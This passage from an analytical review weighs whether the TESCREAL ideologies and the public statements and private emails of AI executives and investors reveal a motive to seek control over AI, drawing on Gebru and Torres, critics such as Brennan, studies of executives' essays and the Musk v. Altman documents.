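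One opponent of the TESCREAL critique applied its method to the critics themselves, tracing their warnings about techno-religious fanatics to old theological disputes over postmillennialism, the Christian belief that people will build God's kingdom before Christ returns. If a view's origins were enough to discredit it, the TESCREAL critique would be discredited too.

Gebru and Torres's claim that these ideologies descend from eugenics matters more if eugenic attitudes survive in them, and there is some support for that. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, review research that criticizes intelligence tests as racist and ableist, and argue that every definition of AGI includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. Someone who ranks people by intelligence may well conclude that the most intelligent should decide for everybody else. That belief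 would be a motive for seeking control of AI, though a different one from the hope of utopia. Gebru and Torres document the attitude mostly through what people wrote and whom they praised. To connect it with control, they would need to show that it affected a decision about who should run an AI project.

### The same people and the same money

Gebru and Torres list in a table who belongs to which movement. They also name wealthy people who subscribe to at least part of the bundle or share its vision of the future, among them Musk, Andreessen, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They estimate that such donors have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. A Globaia guide based on the paper repeats its caveat that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideas.

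Personal connections link the TESCREAL movements to AI companies. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Summit, a series of conferences, with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Thiel became an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. Goertzel, who once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, got the term AGI from Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind. Gebru adds that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because it was not committed enough to effective altruism, and then raised hundreds of millions of dollars from donors in the movement, mostly from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. In *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry, Torres dates the bundle's great influence in Silicon Valley from about 2015.

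Hughes and Sennesh compare this way of drawing connections to a conspiracy theory about a cabal of elites. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Gebru and Torres rely on published writings, known investments and job histories, and do not have to suppose secret coordination as a conspiracy theorist does. One reader who disliked the conspiracy charge said that all the labels except cosmism plainly overlap, and that grouping people in an unflattering way does not make anyone a conspiracy theorist.

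The comparison is a stronger objection to Torres's later claim that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. According to Torres, most of them do not use the word because the belief is too common to need a name, just as few people announce that the Earth is round. This makes the claim very hard to disprove, since a person's failure to call themselves a transhumanist no longer counts against it. Torres had no survey to support the claim, and neither did a sceptical reader who guessed that only 5–10% of adults in Silicon Valley, and fewer than 20% of employees at technology companies, want to re-engineer humanity into a posthuman species.

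The cases of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, show how difficult it is to infer people's ideology from their associates. Gebru says that neither man belonged to the TESCREAL bundle before he began warning about extinction, and she attributes the change to personal contact. Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI. But both men also understood the technology and had watched it improve quickly, which could have alarmed them without transhumanist influence. Brennan argues that most of the dispute is over facts like these, since someone who expects AI to endanger humanity within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy.

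Money can also change a movement's beliefs. In *Left Transhumanism*, a conversation between two left-wing transhumanists, one recalled that people at the World Transhumanist Association began to talk about seasteading, the project of founding new societies at sea, when Thiel's money started to arrive. The speaker had wanted treatments for ageing that everyone could get, not just people able to fly to an island with unregulated clinics. This is one person's memory, but in it the donor's politics spread to the movement rather than the reverse. A billionaire's grant to a transhumanist group is therefore poor evidence that transhumanism explains what the billionaire does elsewhere.

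### One future or several

Gebru and Torres argue that the hope that AGI will bring utopia and the fear that it will kill everyone come from the same belief, that an AGI with the right values would solve humanity's problems and one with the wrong values would destroy it. They say the leaders of those who believe this consider the potential benefits worth the risk. Torres's 2023 Truthdig article for a general audience, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, traces AI's boosters and its "doomers" to common origins. In this account, both groups want the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

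In an essay published about two months after the paper, Brennan replied that Torres rarely separates what people believe from the assumptions behind the conversations they join. An effective altruist may accept the arguments that AI is dangerous, and so join a debate that transhumanists started, without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give a similar warning in one sentence of their introduction, saying that AGI's sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, "risk" treating their target as more uniform than it is. They are critical of AGI themselves, and their warning is not a finding about the seven movements. Blili-Hamelin also worked on *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which cites the TESCREAL paper.

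Their survey does show how much definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and his co-author Bhaskar proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Someone could want any of these machines without caring about space colonization.

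Critics sometimes blur the movements in the way Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn about. For example, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Andreessen's demand for faster AI as a longtermist obligation. But the deaths Andreessen wants AI to prevent come from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so a reader could accept his argument without caring about the far future.

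Torres has since defended the acronym in a newsletter. Torres denies ever having said that all seven movements are the same, and gives a test for membership. A "TESCREAList" must believe that people ought to create one or more posthuman species, either machines that replace humans or humans transformed by technology. This leaves out some effective altruists, and Torres allows that Gebru may use the term differently. Torres attributes the remaining disagreements to what Freud called the narcissism of small differences. Torres imagines a wall map of ideologies six feet wide, on which the seven would look separate from close up but would merge from across the room, while the position Torres shares with Gebru would be more than five feet away.

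Torres compares Yudkowsky with Guillaume Verdon, also known as Beff Jezos. Both hope that superintelligent minds will eventually spread through the universe and harvest the energy of the stars. The only important difference Torres sees is that Yudkowsky insists the machines must share human values and would halt research until someone knows how to ensure that they do.

The new test meets much of Brennan's complaint, but it means that a founder who wants AGI in order to cure cancer or sell software can no longer serve as an example of the ideology at work. The difference between Yudkowsky and Verdon, though it may look small from a distance, leads them to nearly opposite answers about who should control AI, with Yudkowsky favoring governments and Verdon favoring competing companies.

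Torres also challenges critics to explain the race to superintelligence exhaustively without mentioning all seven ideologies. Perhaps nobody can, but an exhaustive explanation would also have to include video-game chips and the advertising revenue that paid for Google's research. An ideology can be part of the explanation whether or not it made anyone want control, and however much it did.

### "Safety" as a shield

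In an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres start their charge of rationalization with the claim that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test one that is supposed to do everything. In their account, companies build such systems anyway, and presenting AGI as a safety problem lets them describe themselves as guardians of humanity's future while they release unsafe products and gather power. Gebru and Torres add that describing software as humanlike helps companies escape responsibility for what it does.

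Talk of extinction can also make complaints about present harms seem petty. Gebru says she lost her job at Google partly for raising concerns about language models. She says that when CNN later asked Hinton about those concerns, he called them minuscule compared with his own. She contrasts OpenAI's announcements about saving humanity with the experience of the Kenyan workers who screened disturbing material for ChatGPT. One of them said that five months of this work had affected him so badly that he lost his family.

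She also argues that the rich find these beliefs attractive because nobody in the movement tells billionaires to stop being billionaires or to give their money to people alive today. Instead, they hear that humanity needs their intellect and their fortunes. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which maps the dispute between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers, records a related suspicion that elites dwell on extinction because it is the one danger from AI that would reach them as soon as everyone else. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the TESCREAL critique to the treatment of Black people in AI safety. It argues that fear of an apocalypse drives believers to build AGI first instead of stopping them from building it.

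These accusations combine two different explanations. One is that the ideologies drive the race to AGI, as Gebru and Torres write, which would mean that believers are sincere and their vision is a motive. The other is that companies talk about safety to avoid being held to account, which would make the talk a rationalization for some other motive. Both could be true within one company, for example if a sincere founder employs a cynical lobbyist, but evidence for one explanation is not evidence for the other. The argument in *Whose Safety?* about fear of an apocalypse depends on the fear being real. Gebru's remark about billionaires concerns how convenient the ideologies are for them, and would hold even if none of them believed in those ideologies.

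The beliefs also suit billionaires less well than she suggests. Effective altruists urge rich people to give away a great deal of money, and Brennan notes that the movement's large funders, such as Open Philanthropy, support both causes that help people now and causes aimed at the future. Yudkowsky wants AI companies to stop their research, a view that is of little use to an owner looking for an excuse. Effective accelerationism is far more convenient for someone who owns an AI company, so the charge fits it better.

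Judging by the critics' own recollections, the charge that these beliefs are an excuse for control seems not to fit the earliest believers. Gebru recalls hearing, more than ten years before the Truthdig event, that Thiel had told an effective altruism conference to make AI the top priority. She says people with such views were then on the fringe, and many in the field laughed at Musk's warnings. Torres, who was a longtermist at the time, remembers how hard it was to persuade anyone in power to take superintelligence seriously. People who held the belief when it brought ridicule were not using it to excuse control over a valuable industry, so the charge is more plausible against those who adopted the language after AI became valuable.

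Gebru's account of Musk comes closer to a test of motive than anything in the eugenics history. She thinks he has been consistent, though many people say he contradicts himself by warning about AI while building it. In her view, he predicts an apocalypse whenever he cannot control a company that says it is building AGI. He did so after Google bought DeepMind and again when Microsoft's money was flowing into OpenAI, and each time he then backed or announced a project of his own. A man who wanted power and used the danger as an excuse would behave like this, but so would a man who sincerely believed he was the only careful person trying to build AGI. To tell these motives apart, it would help to know how Musk reacts to a rival he admits is careful, and whether he keeps warning about AI when he is in charge.

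She is just as scornful of OpenAI's early statement that it would consider its mission complete if somebody else achieved beneficial AGI. Yet a believer who does not want power should make this promise. It is easy to make while no rival is close to succeeding, so the evidence of the company's motives is whether it keeps the promise.

### Thought experiments and conduct

Torres also worries about what believers might do with power, whatever their reason for wanting it. Torres left longtermism partly after reading about utopian movements that became violent. Many of these movements had combined a vision of paradise with broadly utilitarian reasoning, and Torres saw the same combination among longtermists. If the end is utopia and the end justifies the means, it is hard to say which means are forbidden. Torres quotes Bostrom's description of the worst disasters of the past century as "mere ripples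 on the surface of the great sea of life".

Torres cites another example, Yudkowsky's thought experiment about whether it would be worse to torture one person for 50 years or to give an unimaginably large number of people a barely noticeable speck in the eye. Yudkowsky prefers the torture. Brennan replies that nobody will ever be in a position to hand out that many specks, and that moral philosophers routinely invent repugnant cases to find the limits of their principles, such as whether to rescue one child or ten embryos from a burning building. Philosophers also treat an argument that appears to justify killing people for a minute reduction in the risk of extinction as a paradox rather than as advice.

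Brennan writes that members of these movements talk of "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they refuse to follow an argument beyond some point. If an argument seems to justify genocide, they think it far more likely that the person reasoning has made a mistake. This is sensible, but Brennan concedes that few of them can give a principled reason for stopping at one point rather than another. That hardly matters for an ordinary member who donates to malaria charities, but if the head of an AI company reasons this way, everyone else has to depend on that person's common sense.

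Brennan finds that Torres has not shown these movements doing anything extreme. Torres objects to activities such as raising money, advising governments, winning over influential people and coaching members on how to talk to journalists, but all social movements do these things. Effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud, and their main careers organization, 80,000 Hours, advises people against taking harmful jobs.

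Brennan is right that this is far from a coup, but a movement can gain a lot of influence over AI by ordinary, lawful means such as raising money and advising governments. Brennan's defence is also about the movements' members in general, whereas the accusation about power is mainly aimed at a few founders and funders, whose opportunities for gaining it are very different.

Brennan also accuses Torres of utopian thinking. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, and Brennan cannot see how anyone would enforce one without some threat of military force. Torres has also called for slowing or halting technological innovation, which Brennan says would kill premature babies and others who depend on machines. Brennan concludes that the two sides disagree only about what utopia should look like. This conclusion goes too far, because Torres does not propose to run the institutions that would enforce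 a moratorium, and someone who wants to stop a technology has less to gain from owning it. But the exchange shows that transhumanists are not the only people willing to coerce others for the sake of a better future.

Critics can also demand accountability without relying on this history. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme claims about superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful, weaken AI governance. A regulator who agreed could hold a company responsible for its products without deciding whether its founder was a eugenicist, or even whether the founder was sincere.

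### The critique since 2025

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, shifts the argument from the ideologies' origins to present-day statements. The essay opens with a *New York Times* interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He added that he wanted technology to transform people's whole bodies, but would rather keep his own body than become a computer program.

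Torres therefore distinguishes Thiel from "digital eugenicists", who want to do without biology. Some of them hope to upload their own minds. Altman, for example, signed up with a company that planned to preserve customers' brains for this purpose. Torres objects that an upload would be a copy and not the same person. If two copies were both the original person and one of them died, that person would be both alive and dead.

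Other digital eugenicists would let independent machines replace humanity. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier said in an interview that he meets many people in AI who think it would be good if machines wiped out humanity. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, who does market research on AI, held a symposium on the "worthy successor" in a San Francisco mansion. These examples show that some people in the industry hold successionist views. Lanier's remark suggests that such views are not rare, but a symposium of invited guests is little evidence of how common they are.

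Torres's distinctions also help identify a motive that is often overlooked in the dispute over eugenics. Someone who expects AI to let him live forever has a strong personal reason to make sure it arrives in time and works for him. This self-interest could lead him to seek control as surely as concern for humanity or love of power could. A successionist who expects to die and leave the universe to machines has no such reason, though the two would look alike from a distance.

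The astrophysicist Adam Becker independently reached a similar view of Silicon Valley. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that many investors and executives share. Reviewing the book for Lawfare, the political scientist Henry Farrell compared AGI to the philosopher's stone, which alchemists hoped would bring them endless wealth and life. The Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money searching for it. Farrell worries that such ideas now affect how policymakers understand national security.

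The comparison illustrates sincere belief better than rationalization. Rudolf was already emperor and did not need alchemy to justify his rule, and his belief in it made him poorer. The comparison fits AI companies less well because they have working products to sell and their owners have grown richer. Their faith and their financial interests favor the same actions, so an outsider cannot judge how deep the faith goes by what they sacrifice for it.

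Maréchal (2026) makes the most severe version of the accusation in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*. Maréchal calls the belief in AGI a cult and accuses its billionaire members of a "coup from above", a phrase borrowed from the scholar Shoshana Zuboff. Maréchal argues that they ultimately aim to automate away human labour and autonomy and replace democracy with rule by a few oligarchs. Maréchal is willing to drop the acronym because colleagues in civil society find it off-putting, but keeps the substance of the critique.

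Until 2025, Maréchal thought these ideas too outlandish to debate. Maréchal now argues that outsiders underestimate the believers because they cannot accept that anyone really thinks this way. The essay therefore mainly argues that the vision is a motive. But Maréchal also calls the promise of AGI typical Silicon Valley hype, and says that SpaceX relied on it to attract investors to its June 2026 share offering. An executive can believe a claim and also profit from repeating it, so the profit does not show whether the belief is sincere.

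Maréchal also uses the word "coup" more loosely than Davidson and colleagues do. The evidence about Musk includes his use of wealth to influence elections and his part in dismantling American aid programmes. These are serious exercises of power, but they are not obviously steps towards a posthuman future, and a billionaire with no interest in AI might do the same for ordinary political reasons. Maréchal names a second source of the new politics, the anti-democratic philosophy known as the Dark Enlightenment. If that philosophy alone is enough to make someone want to end democracy, the hope of superintelligence may accompany that desire without causing it.

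### What descent can reveal about motive

Gebru and Torres's genealogy establishes that hopes of a posthuman future were circulating among the founders and funders of AI companies before those companies existed. The hopes could therefore have been a motive, and publicists did not invent the whole vision later to sell a product. But Gebru and Torres did not compare these founders with equally ambitious people who had never heard of transhumanism, so the genealogy does not show what any particular founder would have done without those hopes.

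The eugenic ancestry is weaker evidence of motive than the more recent history. Even if every belief in the bundle came from Galton through an unbroken chain of teachers and pupils, an engineer at the end of that chain might want AGI to cure a sick parent and might never have heard of Galton. A critic who infers the engineer's motive from Galton's views would have to show that the engineer still holds those views and that they affect what the engineer does.

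Convenience is also a weak guide to sincerity, because people can sincerely believe what benefits them. Many kings surely believed that God had chosen them to rule. The doctrine benefited them and they had little reason to examine it, but they were not necessarily lying, and some risked their lives for it. A founder who believes that humanity needs him in charge may be in the same position. His sincerity would not make him right or safe to obey, and it could make him harder to remove, because he might refuse a buyout that someone interested only in money would accept.

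It would count against such a founder if his beliefs changed whenever his interests did. If he thought a single controller too dangerous while a rival was ahead, but found reasons to accept one once he was ahead, his ambition would be shaping his vision. Only a record of what he said at both times could show this.

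## What AI executives and investors say in public

Many AI executives and investors have described their views in essays, opinion articles and interviews. They were addressing customers, regulators, investors and possible recruits, so these statements may not show what they believe. Several researchers have studied the statements, mostly to find out how they make the power of AI companies seem natural or deserved.

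### Measuring faith in technology

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts by seven leaders. The "doctrine" is excessive trust in technology's ability to solve complex social problems. To avoid picking only texts that suited the argument, Pérez-Urbina first listed 19 people with power over how companies fund and build AI. They were the chief executives and technology chiefs of Nvidia and of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market, the managing partners of large venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

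In March 2025, Pérez-Urbina searched for blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters about the effects of technology on society that were at least 750 words long and published since 2017. The search found 32. Pérez-Urbina then chose two texts by each of the seven writers who had written the most and published most often. These writers were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

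A study of AI leaders' utopias left out Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because they had no eligible text and spread their views by other means, such as interviews and social media. This is a serious gap, since Hassabis offers one of the plainest examples of such a utopia. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* quotes a 2025 interview in which he hoped that AGI would cure terrible diseases and find new sources of energy, after which people would colonize the galaxy.

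Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences. Some labels mark faith in technology, such as belief in a near-utopian future, and others mark how the writer responds to a worry about AI. Each label is worth one or two points, and the totals are per thousand words. Suppose a 2,000-word text has six sentences that call technology the engine of progress, at two points each, and four that overrate efficiency, at one point each. Those 16 points come to 8 per thousand words. If responses to worries add 2 per thousand, and other sentences score 5 per thousand against the doctrine, the text's "adherence" is 10 − 5 = 5. A second score measures balance by dividing the smaller total by the sum of both. Here it is 5/15, or about 0.33, and an even balance would be 0.5.

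The leaders differed widely. Andreessen's texts were extreme examples of one-sided enthusiasm, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored heavily against the doctrine. Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the claim that technology drives progress. Thirteen acknowledged some risk, and each then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. The other text, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), acknowledged no concerns.

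The figure of 13 is less damning than it sounds, because few executives would name a danger and then say nothing about dealing with it. The scoring also gives two points for any technological remedy, even when technology is the sensible remedy. Pérez-Urbina tried to limit bias by being open about the method and reading each text both sympathetically and critically. Having a second reader code the same sentences without knowing who wrote them would have been a stronger safeguard.

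The study measures optimism about technology, and someone can be very optimistic without wanting power. Its main limitation on the question of control is that no label records who the writer thinks should be in charge of AI. A founder's proposal to prevent misuse by keeping a permanent majority of the votes would count as a non-technological answer to a worry and score two points against the doctrine. Pérez-Urbina noticed "saviorism" in the texts, which is closer to a motive for seeking control, but left it for future research.

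### Two essays compared

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) persuade readers. Altman's essay makes confident predictions in about 1,000 words, while Amodei's is roughly ten times as long and much more cautious. Barkett argues that both men nevertheless use the same four operations to claim authority for their companies.

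| Operation | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaim the role of prophet, then play it | Says the story will not be entirely positive, then promises a tremendous upside | Criticizes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts cures for most diseases and a doubled lifespan |
| Present AGI as history's natural next step | Puts an Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages | Says humanity was already heading towards democracy and AI can get it there sooner |
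| Admit risks without changing the conclusion | Compares workers who fear for their jobs to lamplighters who could not imagine today's prosperity | Lists limits on what intelligence can do, then predicts 50–100 years of biological progress in 5–10 years |
| Make the company seem indispensable without promoting it | Credits "we", meaning all of humanity, with turning sand into intelligent machines | Hardly mentions Anthropic, but describes a future that depends on what such companies build |

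Presenting AGI as history's next step bears most directly on control. Altman summed up the technical breakthrough as "deep learning worked". Barkett points out that this omits the people who chose to pay for deep learning and the researchers who preferred other methods. If AGI is the next age of history, nobody chose it or could have refused it. A reader who accepts this may ask how quickly companies should build AGI, but is unlikely to ask whether somebody else should build it, or whether anyone should.

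Barkett sometimes reads the essays more harshly than their wording supports. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, for instance, Amodei wrote that a good strategy could, if things went well, lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. He saw no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy, and called its triumph "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Barkett nevertheless takes "eternal 1991" as a promise that AGI will make the democracies' victory permanent.

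Barkett's method also makes it hard for an executive to appear innocent. Barkett treats Amodei's criticism of prophets as a way of becoming one, and his near-silence about Anthropic as a way of making it seem indispensable. If Amodei had praised Anthropic on every page, a critic could have used that against him too. Barkett does offer a test, that an honest caveat should narrow the claims that follow it, and Amodei passes it better than Barkett allows. His list of limits leads him to reject a sudden "Singularity", and he is much less confident about politics than about medicine.

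Barkett does not accuse Altman or Amodei of bad faith. The two men have different temperaments and run competing companies, so they had good reason to sound different. Barkett concludes that running a leading AI company pushes people towards this kind of writing, whatever their personal preferences. If that is right, the essays are poor evidence of what either man wants, because someone else in the same job would have written something similar. The conclusion is hard to check because Barkett knew of no other company in a comparable position. Neither Barkett nor Pérez-Urbina compared AI leaders with executives in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, who may also promise a better world that depends on their products.

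### The only safe hands

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan argues, much as Gebru and Torres do, that talk of superintelligence turns a few companies into "humanity's reluctant guardians". Each company's leaders justify racing by saying that the others are less careful. One company points to China, another to a rival that gives its models away, and going faster comes to look like the cautious choice. O'Sullivan observes that the role of guardian conveniently requires huge investment, little regulation and concentrated decision-making.

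This is the public version of the argument that a founder must take control because the alternative is a reckless competitor. O'Sullivan's description fits some leaders better than others. Amodei has campaigned for laws requiring AI companies to be more open about their systems, and for limits on selling advanced chips to China. The chip limits would serve his interests as well as his stated principles, since they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, but he is not asking for AI companies to be left unregulated.

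*Deep Hype* argues that promises about AGI survive disappointment because they concern a transformation of civilization at some indefinite date, which nobody can easily check. Ordinary hype is about a product that soon succeeds or fails. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty. Four are about AGI itself: what it means, what it will do, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. The others are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. The paper argues that this uncertainty lets private companies present themselves as the "rightful stewards" of humanity's technological future. One of its examples is Altman, who warned the US Senate about AI in 2023. He was helping to create a world full of AI while also selling a solution to its problems through Worldcoin, a project that offers identity checks and shared governance.

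The paper gives no rule for choosing the statements it discusses, and its author used ChatGPT to help find some of the material. Readers therefore cannot tell how many contrary statements the search missed or left out. The claim that nobody can check the promises has also become less convincing. In 2024 Amodei defined powerful AI partly by its ability to prove unsolved theorems and to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. By January 2026 he was reporting that AI was making progress on unsolved mathematical problems and that some of the strongest engineers he knew had handed over almost all their coding to it. A forecast that has begun to come true is harder to dismiss as a way to attract money, though promises about medicine and government will take longer to judge.

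These critics broadly agree about the effect of such writing but not about the intention behind it. O'Sullivan calls the political work of superintelligence talk "very intentional" and says it is really all about profit. *Deep Hype* likewise describes a deliberate strategy. Barkett sees a pressure that comes with the job, while Pérez-Urbina allows that people may hold the doctrine without being aware of it. All of them relied on public statements and actions, which fit all of their explanations. Supporting the accusation of intent would require evidence of what executives said in private.

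In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes from this that saving humanity had never been the goal. This may be true of Microsoft, which had billions invested. But an employee who sincerely thought Altman was the best person to deliver safe AGI would have made the same threat as one who cared only about money.

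### What the leaders ask for

Andreessen is the most utopian of these writers and asks for the least central control. In his manifesto he wrote that more technology can solve any material problem, and he named as an enemy the precautionary principle, which holds that people should hold back a new technology until they have good reason to think it safe. He wants nobody to restrain the builders. That could give enormous power to whoever wins the AI race, but he is not arguing that any particular person should rule.

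Altman promised in *The Intelligence Age* that everyone's life could become better than anyone's is now. According to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), he also warned that without enough infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and would mainly serve the rich. His remedy was to build more computing capacity, which his company also needs in order to grow. The argument may still be right, since scarcity does raise prices, but an owner who wanted to expand for any other reason could use it too.

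OpenAI's *Our principles* says that either a handful of companies will use and control superintelligence, or people will hold power in a decentralized way. OpenAI prefers the second and wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". This overlooks the difference between using a system and controlling it. A company could keep a promise of wide access, with a billion people using its model, and still decide alone what the model may do, how much it costs and when to withdraw it. Those users would be better off than if only the company had access, and some might use the model to start businesses or organize politically, but they would have no say in these decisions.

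Amodei makes the most ambitious proposal, though it would put governments in charge. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he recommends an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in AI by securing its supply of chips, building quickly and keeping key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would then use AI to achieve military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing. If the coalition acted as one, the result would come close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Private AI companies would also gain influence, because the plan depends on their close cooperation with governments.

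Amodei justifies this plan mainly by fear. AI could give dictators better propaganda and surveillance, and he thinks AI-powered authoritarianism is too terrible to contemplate. The hopeful parts of the essay, if anything, weaken the case for the plan. He discusses *The Player of Games*, a novel by Iain M. Banks in which a man from a free and generous society defeats an emperor at the empire's own game, and takes the story to show that fairness and cooperation tend to win. If they reliably did, democracies would have much less need to get so far ahead. Control seems necessary to him because democracies could lose, although the future he hopes for makes a loss look worse.

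When Douthat asked Thiel in 2025 whether the human race should endure, Thiel hesitated. His hesitation is even weaker evidence about whether he wants to control AI, because the question was about who should inhabit the future, not who should govern AI in the meantime. Someone who wants humanity to change beyond recognition might try to direct the change, or might invest in several companies and wait.

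### Warnings about their own power

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that it was dangerous "to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world". He returned to the subject at much greater length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, where he ranked the groups he feared might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admitted that including AI companies was awkward for the head of one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

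He includes AI companies because they control the data centres, understand the models best and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people every day. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they could use their products to "brainwash" their customers. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders, is adequate for them. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to turn their products into propaganda. The second promise would address one of the routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which a few people have exclusive use of the best AI.

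Amodei also worries that AI will concentrate wealth in too few hands. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American economic output, which would be $600 billion today. Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote, and Amodei expects AI to create personal fortunes in the trillions. He fears that a small group could then direct government policy, while ordinary citizens lost their influence because the economy no longer needed their work.

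In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which had come about "almost by accident", and that there was a certain randomness to who ended up leading the companies. Chance may well explain why these particular people succeeded, but not why they tried, since raising billions of dollars for a leading AI company takes deliberate effort.

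Such warnings are some evidence against the view that leaders use their visions only to excuse their own power, since an executive with that aim would have little reason to tell the public to watch AI companies closely. But a warning can also benefit the person who gives it. It may win the trust of regulators, customers and worried researchers, and it does that person little harm until somebody acts on it. Amodei's ranking also puts China first, and denying it advanced chips, which he considers perhaps the most important remedy, would help American companies stay ahead.

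Checking whether a leader's views change with his interests is more informative. Pérez-Urbina found that five of the seven authors expressed more faith in technology in their later text than in their earlier one. Pichai, for example, argued for regulating AI in 2020, but in 2025 stressed that policy must not hold back innovation. Pérez-Urbina links the shift to the commercial boom, competition with China and a new American government, which suggests that the authors' interests were shaping their beliefs. But AI had also improved greatly, which gave honest people a reason to expect more from it. Two texts per author, often written for different readers, are too few to separate these explanations.

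In 2024, Amodei devoted a single sentence to the danger of companies concentrating power. By 2026, after a year in which Anthropic's value had grown more than sixfold, he had expanded this warning into a list of dangers and proposed restrictions. A simple theory of self-interest would predict the opposite, so the change is modest evidence of his sincerity. He also wrote that those who lead the AI boom should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power. He cited a pledge by Anthropic's founders to donate 80% of their wealth, but gave no comparable figure for power.

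## What OpenAI's founders said in emails and in court

Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI made public what its founders wrote to one another while deciding who should control it. He accused the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity he had funded into a business that made them rich. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and lawyers disclosed years of emails and texts as well as Brockman's private journal. Many of the messages up to 2018 are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection on LessWrong that marks the ones OpenAI published on its blog.

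The writers were mostly trying to persuade each other, not the public, but the published messages are a selection, since each side had reason to release what helped its case. One commenter on the collection, who had read leaked emails from people in similar positions, observed that people discuss power by phone to avoid leaving a paper trail. OpenAI's founders often arranged to talk or meet, so they may have had motives they never put in writing.

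### Documents of 2015 and 2016

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google already owned DeepMind. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. AI executives now make much the same argument in public when they warn that a less careful rival would otherwise win. Altman did not yet have an AI company to defend when he made it, but he was trying to win Musk's support.

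A month later, Altman proposed that the project try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment". He thought this kind of future was the safest because it spread power widely. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

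Altman apparently saw no conflict between empowering everybody and letting five people settle the hard cases. His email mentions no way for the public to choose or remove them. But he was not asking for sole command, and in his first message he had promised to support all regulation. By November the five had become a nonprofit board made up of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders whom the three would elect. Anyone who wanted to release technology that might endanger humanity would need the board's consent.

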